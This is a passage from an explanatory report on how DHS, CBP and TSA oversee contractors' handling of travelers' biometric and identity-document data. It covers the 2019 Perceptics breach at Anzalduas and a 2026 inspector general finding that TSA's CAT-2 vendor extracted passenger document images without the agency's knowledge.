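- It must immediately preserve copies of the affected systems, and keep monitoring data for at least 180 days after the report.
- When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the information, as the contract directs, and certify that it has wiped its files.

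The clause counts breaches of security policy as incidents, as well as thefts. An engineer who copies passenger images to an unapproved laptop has therefore caused a reportable incident, even if nobody outside the company sees them. However, the one-hour reporting deadline starts only when somebody discovers the incident. The people most likely to notice are the engineer's colleagues, who may regard the copying as normal work.

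Extra terms apply when a contractor handles protected information on a federal information system, which can include one the contractor runs for the agency. The contractor needs an authority to operate, a formal permission that normally lasts three years and that the government can revoke at any time. An independent assessor must check the security controls before the permission is granted. The contractor must also give DHS and the inspector general access to its premises, databases and staff for inspections.

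DHS added the clause through a rule that took effect on July 21, 2023. DHS (2023) cited an "urgent need" to protect this kind of information, although the rule had been pending for six years. The rule also updated a clause on employee access and, according to Crowell & Moring's *Homeland Cybersecurity* (2023), added a new clause on notifying affected people and paying for credit monitoring. The employee-access clause requires training within 60 days of the contract award and a refresher every two years, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DHS Releases Final Rule on Safeguarding CUI After Six Year Wait* (2023).

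It is unclear whether the 2023 text binds the CAT-2 vendor. TSA announced the vendor's contract in April 2023, three months before the rule took effect. A new clause doesn't normally change an existing contract unless both sides amend it. DHS had been using special clauses with similar duties since 2015, so the contract may well contain an older version.

Even for a new contract, a contracting officer has to decide whether the clause applies. DHS tells officers to insert it when a company's employees will have access to protected information, or when the company will collect or maintain such information. An officer who believed that a machine never kept passenger data might conclude that the contract for repairing the machine did not need the clause.

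### How a clause reaches a subcontractor

An agency signs its contract with a prime contractor, which may hire subcontractors to do part of the work. The agency generally has no contract with the subcontractors, so it relies on the prime contractor to pass on its rules. The safeguarding clause requires the prime contractor to include the same clause in every subcontract that involves protected information, and to make subcontractors do the same with the companies they hire.

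For example, TSA buys touchless identity-checking units for its airline crew lanes from ReliaSource, a small company in Baltimore. ReliaSource's subcontractors include Kiosk Information Systems in Colorado and Dell Federal Systems, according to Biometric Update's *TSA plans new biometric buildout for airline crew access lanes*. If TSA's contract includes the clause and Kiosk's employees will handle crew members' photographs, ReliaSource has to put the clause in Kiosk's subcontract. If Kiosk hires a local repair firm whose staff will see the photographs, Kiosk has to put the clause in that firm's contract too.

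A subcontractor must report incidents directly to the agency's security operations center, so the agency doesn't have to wait for each company in the chain to decide whether to mention the problem. The subcontractor must also tell the company above it, which informs the prime contractor.

A clause missing from a subcontract is hard for the agency to spot, because it may not know that a third-tier repair firm exists. A subcontractor can also break a rule it has been given. In 2019, hackers stole data from a CBP subcontractor that had copied travelers' photographs against the agency's rules.

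### Airlines as partners

Airlines and airports that partner with CBP buy the gate cameras themselves and have no purchase contract with the agency, according to *Facial Recognition Technology*, Gambler's (2022) testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of GAO. CBP sets the conditions for connecting to its matching service in its business requirements document. Partners must delete each photograph after sending it, may not use it for their own business, and must let CBP audit them. They see only whether the passenger matched.

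CBP's partners take part voluntarily, and CBP doesn't pay them for the cameras, so it can't withhold payment as an agency could with a vendor. Its strongest sanction is to disconnect a partner, but it would then lose departure records it wants. CBP officials told GAO that they wanted to keep good relations with airlines in order to recruit more of them. That gives the agency a reason to avoid disputes, though it doesn't rule out strict enforcement.

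CBP also has less control over repairs at the gate. In a 2019 operational test, its test agent rated technical support "not suitable" because the airline or its support staff, not CBP, handled faults. The agent did not evaluate privacy compliance, including whether the systems were secure and limited who could log in, because the available data were insufficient.

The ban on keeping photographs applies only to those taken for CBP. HSToday reported in 2022 that an airline could take separate photographs for commercial purposes under its own agreement with the traveler, although no partner had told CBP that it planned to. Privacy groups told GAO they were worried that airlines might use gate photographs for purposes such as lounge admission. Industry representatives replied that airlines and airports did not want to keep the photographs because of the risk and liability. That is plausible while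 the photographs have little commercial value, but an airline that wanted to use face recognition to admit travelers to its lounges might accept the risk.

### GAO's audit of partner oversight

For its September 2020 audit, GAO visited airports in Atlanta, Las Vegas and Orlando, a seaport in Florida and a land crossing in Arizona. It read the program's documents and interviewed CBP, Delta, an airline trade group and privacy advocates. It compared CBP's practice with the Fair Information Practice Principles, privacy standards that DHS adopted in 2008. One principle calls for audits of how an organization actually uses personal data.

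GAO cautioned that the sites it visited did not represent every location. It also did not assess the systems' security or how well CBP oversaw that security. The audit could therefore establish whether CBP was checking its partners, but not whether any airline was secretly keeping photographs.

By May 2020, CBP had audited one of its more than 20 airline partners. GAO's web summary gives the number of partners as 27, but in the report 27 is the number of airports with gate cameras. Airlines had been using the system since 2017 and cruise lines since 2018, but CBP did its first audit in March 2020, after more than 7 million travelers had gone through the face check. CBP had not audited any of its contractors for privacy or security before the 2019 breach.

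CBP officials said audits had not been a priority because contractors and partners could not access the agency's internal databases. They also believed the companies had no incentive to keep photographs for unauthorized purposes. Restricting database access does little to address the concern about airlines, because an airline that takes the picture with its own camera already has a copy.

The agency's security staff also said it was unclear whether an audit would have found the weakness behind the 2019 breach, because the rules already prohibited contractors from removing data. An audit that only checked for such a rule would have missed the weakness, but trying to copy a file from the machine to a USB drive would have been much more likely to reveal it. CBP later banned USB drives and other personal drives in its pilot tests.

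GAO recommended that CBP develop and carry out a plan to audit how partners, contractors and vendors used personal information. CBP agreed and said it had given GAO an audit plan in April 2020. The plan included security scans, interviews with partners' technology departments, and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system. CBP promised four to six reviews a year once pandemic travel restrictions ended, but GAO found that it had no timetable for auditing every company.

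### What CBP did next

GAO now lists the recommendation as closed and implemented. According to GAO, CBP conducted one assessment in fiscal year 2020, assessed five locations in 2021, conducted four assessments in 2022 and planned four more for 2023. CBP also intended to start assessing seaports by fiscal year 2024. At four assessments a year, CBP would need at least five years to assess 20 partners once each.

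According to HSToday, CBP had completed six assessments when its privacy office evaluated the matching service in 2022, and none had found a partner storing photographs after the match. CBP inspected the actual equipment, so the results are better evidence than a partner's written promise. However, CBP carried out the assessments itself and depends on the airlines' cooperation, and an assessment can't show how a partner will configure its cameras a year later.

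The privacy office's evaluation relied on existing documents and a questionnaire. CBP had first told Congress it would finish the evaluation in 2019. GAO had already pointed out that the office did not intend to check whether each partner, contractor or vendor followed the rules.

In July 2022, Gambler testified that CBP still needed to audit its contractors and vendors, along with partners at land crossings and seaports. Nanette Barragán, who chaired the subcommittee, described the audits so far as a small sample, according to Nextgov's *Audits of CBP's Facial Recognition Partners Vital to Building Trust, Lawmaker Says* (2022).

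GAO closed the recommendation after CBP sent it more documents that December. GAO's explanation describes assessments of partners' equipment at airports and the plan for seaports, but does not mention any audit of a contractor or vendor. CBP may have audited some, but the closed recommendation is weak evidence that anyone regularly checks the companies that build or repair CBP's equipment. The recommendation never applied to TSA, whose face-matching trials GAO considered too limited in 2020 for a full privacy assessment.

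### Controls that leave evidence

To check a company's promise to delete passenger data, an agency needs controls that block copying or record it.

Encryption scrambles stored data so that someone who removes the drive can't read it without a key, but it offers little protection against a technician whose maintenance login unlocks the drive automatically. If the agency holds the key instead, the technician has to ask for it.

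The agency can make casual copying harder by disabling a unit's USB ports or setting them to accept only drives it has registered. This would not stop a technician from sending images over a network or photographing the screen with a phone. After the 2019 breach, CBP restricted removable media on systems that collect images. It also made more use of data-loss protection software, which looks for sensitive files leaving a network and can block them, and improved its audit logs and encryption.

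An extraction log records who copied which files, when and to what device. A technician with administrator rights could edit a log kept on the unit itself, so the unit has to send each entry to a computer that the vendor cannot alter, and someone at the agency has to read the entries.

If copying requires agency approval, the technician asks for particular files and explains the fault, and an agency employee issues a single-use code. Copying without a code is then clearly a violation rather than a misunderstanding about what maintenance includes. But a checkpoint lane might stay closed while the technician waits, so an agency employee would need to be available to respond.

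Developers can often avoid passenger data by using specimen licenses, computer-generated faces or photographs of volunteers. These substitutes work less well for finding faults that appear only with real documents, such as a worn license whose coating reflects the scanner's light. Artificial faces may also vary less than passengers' faces, so a match threshold that works well on them could perform badly at an airport. In these cases, engineers could run their software on real passenger data on the agency's computers and take away only the results.

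The DHS clause requires companies to follow NIST's guidelines for wiping or destroying storage media and to complete a certificate based on NIST's template. The certificate is due when the contract ends, unless the contract sets another date. Under that default deadline, a company could copy images in the first year of a seven-year contract and not have to certify their destruction for six years.

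The certificate also covers only the copies that the company knows about and chooses to list. An agency with an extraction log can check the certificates against it. If the log shows that 400 images left a unit and the certificates cover 380, the company has to explain the other 20.

### Dependence on one supplier

An agency has a harder time enforcing these controls when it cannot easily replace the company. *TSA plans sole-source contract for credentialing technology support* (Kimery, July 2026) reported that TSA intended to give a support contract without competition to Identification Technology Partners, which it considered the only contractor currently able to do the work.

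That contract does not cover CAT-2. TSA's *Credentialing Management Services Request for Info*, an earlier notice that appears to describe the same work, focuses on the identification card that transportation workers carry. In it, TSA asks for expertise in areas including smart cards, biometric readers, encryption, enrollment and reliability testing. Few companies are likely to have experience in all of these, and whoever supports such a system gains knowledge that a competitor would need time to acquire. Federal rules allow an agency to skip competition when only one company can meet its needs, and the plan does not imply that this company did anything wrong.

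Biometric Update reported that three vendors submitted quotes for the original crew-lane order, which ReliaSource won in September 2025. TSA had built its applications around a particular combination of tablets, cameras and lenses that DHS's research arm had approved. When TSA wanted more units, it proposed adding about $1.25 million to the existing order without a new competition, arguing that changing contractors would duplicate work at airports and could make it miss its December deadline. TSA also noted that several resellers could supply some of the hardware, so it may be able to hold a competition later.

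A buyer of proprietary equipment depends on the manufacturer from the time of purchase. TSA announced in its *Notice of Intent to Acquire Using Other than Full and Open Competition* (2023) that it would have three manufacturers support their own screening machines without competition. Another repair company might lack the designs, spare parts or software to do the work.

TSA held an open competition for CAT-2 but chose a single winner, Idemia. The company was already the incumbent, according to Defense Daily's *TSA Selects IDEMIA For Biometric-Enabled Credential Authentication System*. TSA has since installed more than 2,000 units and trained its officers to use them.

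The government's strongest sanction is DHS's power to revoke a system's authority to operate. But revoking it for every CAT-2 unit would force officers at hundreds of airports to go back to other ways of checking documents. This weakens the sanction, because the company could reasonably doubt that DHS would use it over a dispute about diagnostic files.

Smaller measures would be easier for TSA to use. It could make future orders depend on how the vendor handles data, and write deductions for unauthorized copying into the next contract, as it did for slow repairs in 2014. It could also buy the right to share the technical documentation with another repair company, and have its own staff or an outside firm review the extraction logs.

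## How did a border contractor take 184,000 traveler images?

Between August 2018 and January 2019, a company that serviced cameras for CBP copied about 184,000 photographs of travelers and took them to its own offices. The photographs showed people in vehicles at the Anzalduas land crossing near McAllen, Texas, but the cameras belonged to the Biometric Entry-Exit program, which also runs CBP's face checks at airports. The trial at the crossing matched faces with the Traveler Verification Service, the same system used at airports. After the breach, CBP found that some of its airport equipment needed fixing too.

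The fullest public account is DHS OIG's *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020). The auditors met with more than 100 people and examined more than 250 documents and files, but they did not question the two companies involved or ask them for records. Their account of the companies' actions therefore rests on government records and an investigation by one of the companies.

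### The pilot and its contractors

CBP began the trial, which it called the Vehicle Face System, in 2018. It wanted to know whether cameras could photograph volunteers in vehicles entering and leaving the country at up to 20 miles per hour, and whether the photos would be good enough to match against a gallery of recent travelers. CBP kept the images as test data to measure photo quality and matching accuracy, and did not use them to verify anyone's identity or record border crossings.

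CBP hired Unisys, an information technology company, to design and install the system. Unisys hired Perceptics, of Knoxville, Tennessee, to install its own cameras and support the equipment. Perceptics was already a CBP subcontractor. It supplied license plate readers for Border Patrol checkpoints and did technical work at airports, seaports and land crossings.

The cameras sent each image to a computer in the traffic lane, which forwarded it to a database on CBP's network. Perceptics took its copies from a computer connected to the cameras at the crossing, so securing the central database would not have protected the images.

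### Three repair visits

Perceptics got access to that computer by asking to do routine maintenance. It submitted work tickets through CBP's help desk on at least three dates: August 31 and November 2, 2018, and January 31, 2019. Technicians were to replace camera lenses, switch the cameras to monochrome at CBP's request, and adjust the ground loops, the wires in the road that detect vehicles.

CBP and Unisys approved the tickets, and Perceptics staff did the work. The staff also plugged a portable hard drive into an open USB port and copied images onto it. None of the tickets allowed them to view or take the images.

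Staff at the Knoxville office uploaded the images from the unencrypted drive to a company server. CBP learned of the copying only after hackers had broken into that server. Perceptics then admitted to Unisys that it had downloaded the images.

Unisys concluded that Perceptics wanted the images to improve performance. According to Biometric Update's *CBP biometric pilot data breached from Perceptics winds up on dark web*, reports at the time said the company was training its own face recognition algorithm. Both explanations are plausible, because glare and shadow are hard to imitate and photographs of real drivers behind windshields would be valuable for either purpose. But the auditors did not establish what Perceptics did with the images.

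### The ransom demand

Sometime before May 13, 2019, a hacker attacked Perceptics' network with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The company then received an email from someone calling themselves "Boris Bullet Dodger," who demanded 20 bitcoin within 72 hours and threatened to publish stolen data. Perceptics didn't pay, and the hacker posted more than 9,000 files on the dark web, a part of the internet accessible only with special software.

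The hacker also took contracts, emails, system configurations and technical drawings from CBP's license plate reader programs. The auditors focused on the traveler images, but these documents could have helped someone plan an attack on other CBP equipment.

### What the numbers count

CBP determined that Perceptics' server held 184,000 face image files at the time of the attack. The auditors could not independently confirm how many images had been on the computer at the crossing. After CBP removed duplicates, about 100,000 different images remained. The duplicates could have come from copying the same folder on successive visits.

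The number of people was probably smaller still, because someone who regularly drove through Anzalduas could appear in several photographs. CBP's first public statement, in June 2019, put the number of traveler images at up to 100,000, according to AFAR (2019). That is consistent with the later audit, which used the larger file count in its main findings.

CBP found 19 of the face images on the dark web. That is a minimum for how many got out, since the hacker could have kept the rest or sold them privately. The Register, a British technology site, found at least 4,000 JPG files in the leaked data it obtained, according to Tom's Guide's *U.S. Customs Loses Facial Recognition Photos in Data Breach (Updated)*. CNN's 2019 analysis of the leaked material found at least 50,000 American license plate numbers, according to the network's *Border agency did 'not adequately safeguard' facial recognition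 data, watchdog finds*. Neither count contradicts CBP's 19, because the JPG files were not necessarily face images and CNN was counting plates.

Perceptics' server also held about 105,000 license plate images from earlier projects. CBP had authorized the company to obtain them to improve its plate readers, during a contract from 2008 to 2010 and a trial in 2016. Perceptics could keep them for one year, so some had been on its server at least seven years too long. CBP discovered this only while investigating the theft. Unlike the face images, which Perceptics took without permission, the plate images were exposed because nobody enforced the one-year limit.

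### How much harm it did

The stolen face images were not linked to names or other personal details. CBP's privacy office rated the risk of substantial harm to the people pictured as low. DHS still declared a "major cybersecurity incident," citing possible damage to its reputation and to public confidence.

The auditors warned that as face recognition improves, people could use such images to learn more about the travelers shown. Leaving out names offers limited protection if someone can identify a face with a search tool. The images also came from a known crossing and a fairly short period, so identifying a face could reveal roughly where and when that person had crossed the border.

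The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, later cited the breach in comments urging CBP to pause the extension of facial recognition to vehicles. EPIC argued that CBP had not shown it was able or willing to protect the images.

### How CBP found out

CBP's contract with Unisys already had a one-hour reporting rule like the one in DHS's current clause, but CBP learned of the attack from a news article 11 days after the ransom email. The dates below come from the inspector general's report and a legal analysis on JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms.

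| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13 | Perceptics receives the ransom email and tells the FBI |
| May 17 | Perceptics tells Unisys that it is investigating a possible breach |
| May 24 | CBP reads about the breach, contacts Unisys and informs DHS |
| June 3 | DHS declares a major cybersecurity incident |
| June 8 | CBP notifies Congress |
| June 10 | The Washington Post and The New York Times report the theft |

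Perceptics never told CBP directly about the breach. Unisys knew for a week and chose not to tell CBP immediately. CBP learned of it from an article, probably in The Register, which said the hacker had contacted it in late May, according to Claims Journal's *Customs Says Hack Exposed Traveler, License Plate Images* (2019).

The companies may have wanted to find out what the hacker had taken before they alarmed a customer. The lawyers writing on JD Supra noted that both seemed to have started assessing the damage promptly, and that a full investigation often takes longer than a reporting deadline allows. They advised contractors to send a preliminary report and keep investigating. The clause covered suspected as well as confirmed incidents, so the companies did not need to be certain before they called CBP.

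CBP's public account was also unreliable. It said in June that it had learned of the breach on May 31, a week later than the date in the audit. May 31 may be when CBP confirmed that Perceptics had copied the images, but by then it had already reported the incident to DHS. CBP also said that none of the data had surfaced on the internet or the dark web, but it later found the 19 faces on the dark web.

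The auditors accepted that CBP had notified Congress within the required seven days, which is correct if the period began when DHS declared a major incident. CBP notified Congress 15 days after first learning of the breach.

### Which safeguards failed, and which were missing

CBP had put a good many safeguards in place before the trial, and Perceptics' staff had completed the paperwork:

- Unisys' records showed that they had finished all their required training, including courses on privacy, on computer security and on the responsibilities of users with special access.
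- Staff with access to the network had signed rules of behavior, which commit users to protecting sensitive information.
- The required security clauses had passed correctly from CBP's contract with Unisys into Unisys' contract with Perceptics.
- CBP's program and privacy offices had together written 56 privacy documents while they developed the entry-exit program. These analyzed the privacy risks and explained how CBP would reduce them.

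The clause had reached the subcontractor, and at least one employee had taken the training and signed the agreement but copied the images anyway. The auditors found that the companies had broken three requirements: the signed rules of behavior, the rule that sensitive data may go only on approved, encrypted devices, and the one-hour reporting deadline.

CBP's equipment did not prevent an employee from breaking the rules. The computer accepted an ordinary USB drive and stored the images unencrypted. The auditors concluded that additional controls could have prevented the copying, and CBP's chief information security officer acknowledged the weaknesses at Anzalduas. CBP disabled the USB connections after the breach. Staff said they had finished the software updates needed to encrypt data on similar equipment about four months later.

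CBP also had no system to alert it when somebody copied the files. Perceptics made at least three visits over five months, so an alert during the first could have let CBP prevent the others. CBP's security staff later recommended several fixes that would provide such alerts, including software that monitors sensitive files and software that sends activity logs to a central system.

### Whose fault was it?

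CBP accepted the auditors' recommendations but not their main finding, that it "did not adequately safeguard" the data. Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* reported that CBP's chief accountability officer, Henry Moak, replied that the main issue was "a subcontractor who disregarded the terms of their contract." CBP pointed out that the USB port was inside a locked enclosure. Perceptics had permission to open the enclosure for maintenance but had never asked for access to the data.

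The auditors agreed that Perceptics had broken the rules, but they also held CBP responsible. DHS policy requires each agency to secure its own technology and make sure that contractors follow security standards, and this applied even though the subcontractor had supplied the equipment. Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* quotes Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had likewise argued after the breach that the government remains responsible for Americans' sensitive information when it hires a private company.

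CBP and the auditors agreed on most of what happened, but disagreed about whether an agency adequately protects data by forbidding misuse and keeping outsiders out, or must also guard against people it lets in. The auditors' stricter standard seems better for equipment that needs regular repairs, because blocking outsiders doesn't stop a technician with authorized access from taking data. Perceptics never asked for the data, but that matters little if it could take the data without asking. CBP also showed that a stronger control was practical when it disabled the USB connections.

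### Three months' suspension

CBP removed the equipment involved in the breach from service, canceled Perceptics employees' access to CBP systems, and required Unisys to end the subcontract. In June 2019, it suspended Perceptics from new federal contracts, subcontracts, grants and loans. Under federal law, a suspension is meant to protect the government, not to punish the contractor.

CBP lifted the suspension on September 26, 2019, after Perceptics signed an administrative compliance agreement. A contractor that signs one typically accepts responsibility for its conduct and promises better training, a code of ethics and outside oversight. Breaking the agreement is grounds for debarment, a formal exclusion from federal contracts. The terms of Perceptics' agreement are not public, according to the JD Supra analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether it had specific requirements for passenger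 data or who checked compliance.

Biometric Update reported that CBP had allowed Perceptics to continue working with the agency. The auditors, however, wrote that Perceptics could compete for federal work again but was no longer working for CBP when they finished their fieldwork in October 2019. They do not mention any suspension of Unisys, which had approved the maintenance visits and failed to report the breach on time.

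### The checks at airports

After the breach, CBP's chief information security officer ordered an examination of all the program's cameras and related equipment to find out whether other devices were storing traveler data. By November 8, 2019, staff had visited four airports (Washington Dulles, Chicago O'Hare, Seattle-Tacoma and McCarran in Las Vegas) and a test facility in Sterling, Virginia.

Three of the five sites received a more rigorous forensic examination, which found no traveler biometrics on the devices. That finding covers only those machines on the day of the visit and cannot rule out earlier copying. The program had reached 19 airports by April 2019, so most had not been visited.

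CBP also looked for ways that an insider could remove data and identified potential weaknesses at four airports. Its security staff made ten technical recommendations and three on policy, based on their findings at Dulles and a Unisys laboratory. The technical ones included:

- blocking USB storage devices and encrypting data
- installing software to detect attacks and monitor sensitive files
- obtaining evidence from Unisys that its equipment did not store images, and examining vendors' hard drives to verify it
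- replacing HTTP, the unencrypted method of sending web data, with the encrypted version, HTTPS
- running a penetration test on the live system outside business hours

The recommendation to use HTTPS suggests that at least one connection had been sending data without it. CBP's 2018 privacy assessment described the link between the camera and the matching service as encrypted. The recommendation may concern a different link, but it is still a good reason to test equipment as well as read the documents about it.

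CBP also told all its information technology contractors to sign statements that they were complying with the security terms of their contracts. A signature alone would add little, since Perceptics' staff had already signed the rules they broke. CBP also asked for supporting documents and answers to a security questionnaire, which its staff could check. It was still collecting these documents and answers in October 2019.

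### Three open recommendations

In September 2020, the inspector general recommended that CBP carry out all the fixes its own security staff had proposed, install the additional controls on relevant devices at every existing pilot location, and make a plan to routinely assess other companies' equipment in the entry-exit program.

CBP agreed to all three of the auditors' recommendations and asked them to close the recommendations immediately. It said it had completed its own staff's recommendations, including encryption, device restrictions and penetration testing, between August 2019 and January 2020. It had also written a plan for inspecting contractors' and partners' equipment.

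The auditors classified all three recommendations as "open and resolved," meaning that CBP had agreed to act but had not yet shown that it had finished. They wanted documents proving that CBP had made the fixes, and an explanation of how it would apply the controls at land, air and sea locations. The inspection plan did not appear to cover the entry-exit program specifically, although the breach had occurred in that program.

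A year later, on September 30, 2021, DHS OIG still listed all three recommendations as open. Its next semiannual report listed them as open on March 31, 2022 (DHS OIG, 2022). It is unclear whether the office has closed them since. GAO later closed its own separate recommendation about auditing partners and contractors.

In August 2021, the inspector general's office began a broader audit of how well CBP made its contractors protect sensitive information. It closed the audit without publishing a report, citing its own limited testing and a December 2021 GAO report on how DHS agencies oversaw contractors' handling of personal data.

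TSA's administrator was on the distribution list for the 2020 report on Perceptics, but all three recommendations were addressed to CBP, so TSA had no formal obligation to respond. TSA's own checkpoint vendor was later able to copy passengers' documents without the agency's knowledge.

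## What did the inspector general find at TSA checkpoints in 2026?

The inspector general published the finding about TSA's vendor on September 15, 2026, in the unclassified summary of audit OIG-26-27. The auditors examined how CAT-2 units handle passengers' data and ran covert tests at checkpoints to see whether TSA's technology catches people it should stop. The details of the covert tests are classified, so most of what the public knows about the audit concerns privacy.

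The fullest account is Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), published nine days later on a website openly critical of federal agencies. The article mixes facts with sarcasm, but other writers confirm most of what it reports about the vendor. Its figures for the covert tests are harder to check.

Inspector General Joseph Cuffari announced the audit in early 2025, after a group of senators asked for one. Its stated objective, quoted by the technology news site Slashdot, was to determine how far the technology helps "to identify persons of interest and authenticate flight traveler information" while protecting privacy. DHS OIG (2025) acknowledged in its reply to the senators that they had also asked about TSA's "authorities," meaning its legal power to run the program. The objective does not mention legal authority, so the audit probably does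 not settle whether the program is lawful.

### Prompt deletion and untracked copies

According to van der Velde, the auditors found that TSA's system deleted images on time in routine operations. CaraComp's *TSA Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, adds that the deletion complied with federal rules. Because the auditors are outside the agency, their finding is useful support for TSA's promise to passengers.

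During troubleshooting and software enhancements, the CAT-2 vendor "was able to access and extract sensitive passenger information," including images of driver's licenses and passports, "without TSA's knowledge." The auditors called this a "significant weakness" in the technology's ability to protect passengers' privacy, according to Cope and Ladun (2026) in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

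Bureaucracy Times lists four failures by TSA:

- It had no policy on the vendor's extractions.
- It did not track when data left the system.
- It could not confirm that the vendor had deleted its copies.
- It did not tell the passengers whose documents the vendor had extracted.

TSA had no policy on saving scans, so a technician who saved one was not following or breaking any specific TSA rule. There was also no record of the copying, so TSA had no list of files to check for deletion.

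The missing record would also have made it hard to notify the affected passengers. TSA says its units keep no record of who passed through, so the vendor's copies might be the only evidence of whose documents it had taken. If the vendor deleted them, as it should have, it might be impossible to work out whom to notify. A log showing the unit, the time and the number of images would at least have let TSA announce which checkpoint was affected and when.

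The phrase "was able to" could mean that the vendor extracted images or only that it could have. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) uses the equally ambiguous "could." But the auditors also criticized TSA for not tracking extractions, verifying deletion or informing passengers, and those criticisms would make little sense if the vendor had never copied anything. The vendor very probably extracted some images, but it is unclear how often.

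The phrase "without TSA's knowledge" is also ambiguous. TSA was paying for maintenance and upgrades, so it knew the vendor worked on the machines. It may have known that this work sometimes involved passenger data, but not when. Or it may not have realized that the vendor could take document images off a unit at all, which would be more serious, because TSA would have misunderstood what its own equipment allowed. Bureaucracy Times wrote that TSA "had no idea when this was happening," which fits either explanation.

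### How the vendor could have obtained the images

The vendor could have saved failed scans or turned on a diagnostic log, but its method is not public. How the auditors established that the vendor had access is not public either. They might have watched a repair, found copies on the vendor's computers, or asked its engineers how they diagnosed faults.

The number of passengers affected depends heavily on how the vendor collected the scans. If a technician had saved every scan from one busy podium for an hour, the vendor would have collected about 150 documents, at the 23 seconds per check that DHS's tests averaged. If engineers had instead turned on logging across all 2,100 face-matching units that TSA had in April 2025, and every unit was equally busy, they would have collected more than 300,000 documents in an hour. Nothing suggests that the vendor did this, but the public findings are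 too vague to show whether it saved a few scans or many.

Van der Velde and Bureaucracy Times refer only to "the CAT-2 vendor." They almost certainly mean Idemia, which holds the CAT-2 contract, but a subcontractor's staff could have done some of the copying.

The trade magazine Passenger Terminal Today reported that TSA had revised the program in June 2022 to add face matching and other features, raising the planned number of units from 1,520 to 3,585. The vendor would therefore have more than twice as many machines to maintain. An informal arrangement for handling failed scans might have been manageable in a small trial, but it is much harder to supervise across thousands of machines.

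According to Bureaucracy Times, the privacy board's staff found in 2025 that the DHS chief privacy officer had never done the compliance review of TSA's program that department policy required. TSA had given no schedule for one. A reviewer who asked about vendor access, including how technicians diagnosed a faulty reader, might well have found out about the copying.

### Document images, live photographs and misuse

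The public finding mentions images of licenses and passports, but not the live photographs that CAT-2 takes of passengers. The word "including" leaves open whether the vendor also had access to live photographs, but there is no public evidence that it copied any. Cope and Ladun's full headline refers to "Passenger Facial Recognition Data," which could easily make readers think the auditors had established this.

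A copied license may be worse for the passenger than a copied live photograph. Software can compute a face template from the license portrait, and the license also shows the passenger's name, date of birth, address and license number. Someone who obtained only the live photograph would still have to identify the passenger.

The auditors' finding does not show that the vendor misused the images. TSA had hired the company to maintain and improve these machines, although Bureaucracy Times titled its account "The Vendor Who Let Itself In," which suggests a break-in. No public evidence shows that the vendor sold the images, used them in other products or lost them to hackers, but TSA cannot easily rule these out because it did not track the copies.

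In troubleshooting, a technician usually has little reason to keep a scan once the fault it revealed is fixed. For software enhancement, however, a developer may want to keep scans of worn or unusual licenses and test every new version on them. The resulting improvements could also help the company sell document readers to other customers. The vendor's contract would determine whether it could use passenger data this way, and the public findings do not establish that it broke the contract.

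The number of affected passengers, the dates and the airports are not public. The figure of more than 2,100 machines at 250 airports comes from the privacy board's staff, although CaraComp attributes it to the inspector general's audit. It is the size of the face-matching program in April 2025, not the number of machines the vendor took images from. The finding concerns the podium units, so it is not evidence that anyone copied data from the Touchless ID lane, where passengers normally do not present a document.

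Perceptics, a CBP subcontractor, had also used maintenance work to copy border photographs without the agency's knowledge. DHS OIG (2020) reported that the breach in that case compromised about 184,000 images, at least 19 of which reached the dark web. There is no comparable count for TSA's vendor, and no public evidence that hackers obtained its copies. Perceptics' photographs had no names attached, whereas a license identifies its owner. Perceptics also broke explicit rules against removing data, while TSA had no policy on extractions. That makes the evidence of wrongdoing by TSA's vendor weaker and the case against the agency stronger. After the Perceptics breach, the auditors warned that travelers might become reluctant to let DHS photograph them, but declining the photograph at a TSA podium would not have kept a passenger's license out of the vendor's reach.

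### The covert tests

The covert tests examined whether TSA's facial recognition and identification technology catches fraudulent IDs and persons of interest, according to Bureaucracy Times. They led to three findings and six recommendations. The auditors wrote that further details of the tests were "classified or otherwise not available for public release." The public therefore does not know how many attempts testers made, how many succeeded, or whether the failures came from the machines or the officers.

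Cope and Ladun describe the audit's detailed findings as classified without separating the covert tests from the privacy findings, but the sentence that Bureaucracy Times quotes applies only to the covert tests. The privacy findings may be brief because the inspector general published a summary, so their brevity is not a sign that a secret version contains something worse.

These tests could have supplied evidence that TSA lacks, since the agency has no count of the impostors it has caught or missed. To interpret the results, however, a reader would need to know what each tester tried:

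- A forged license with the tester's own portrait would test the document check and the search of flight records, since the faces would match.
- A look-alike's genuine license would test the face match and the officer.
- A ticket in the real name of a person of interest would test the watch-list check, because the podium camera does not search a gallery of wanted people.

A single success rate would combine the results for these safeguards. If most testers got through with forged documents, for example, better face-matching software would do little to help.

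The full results might not give a precise failure rate either, although a small covert test can still reveal a serious weakness. If testers got through in five of 20 attempts, for example, the observed failure rate would be 25 percent, but with so few attempts the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 9 to 49 percent.

According to Bureaucracy Times, the inspector general considers the program "basically fine," though the phrase is the website's. The three findings suggest that the auditors wanted changes, but they could be anything from minor procedural problems to a reliable way of defeating the checkpoint. A detailed account could help someone evade the checks, so secrecy is not evidence of bad results. Even an overall detection rate, though less revealing than the testers' methods, would help an impostor estimate the chance of getting through.

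### Nine recommendations, one rejected

The six recommendations from the covert tests appear to be separate from the three on privacy, for a total of nine. The table combines the two sets. Van der Velde and CaraComp also report that TSA accepted all three privacy recommendations.

| Part of the audit | Recommendations | Accepted by TSA | Rejected by TSA | Open and unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
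| Covert tests | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 1 | 3 |

The recommendation that TSA rejected therefore came from the covert tests. Neither its content nor TSA's reason for rejecting it is public. Bureaucracy Times argues that the refusal should make the public trust the agency less. That is hard to judge without knowing what the auditors asked for, since TSA could have had a good objection, such as cost or delays at checkpoints. In any case, TSA did not refuse to deal with its vendor's access to passenger data.

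A recommendation is "open and unresolved" when the agency and the auditors have not agreed on corrective action. The recommendation TSA rejected is presumably one of the two unresolved ones from the covert tests. If so, TSA accepted the other but did not satisfy the auditors about how it would carry it out.

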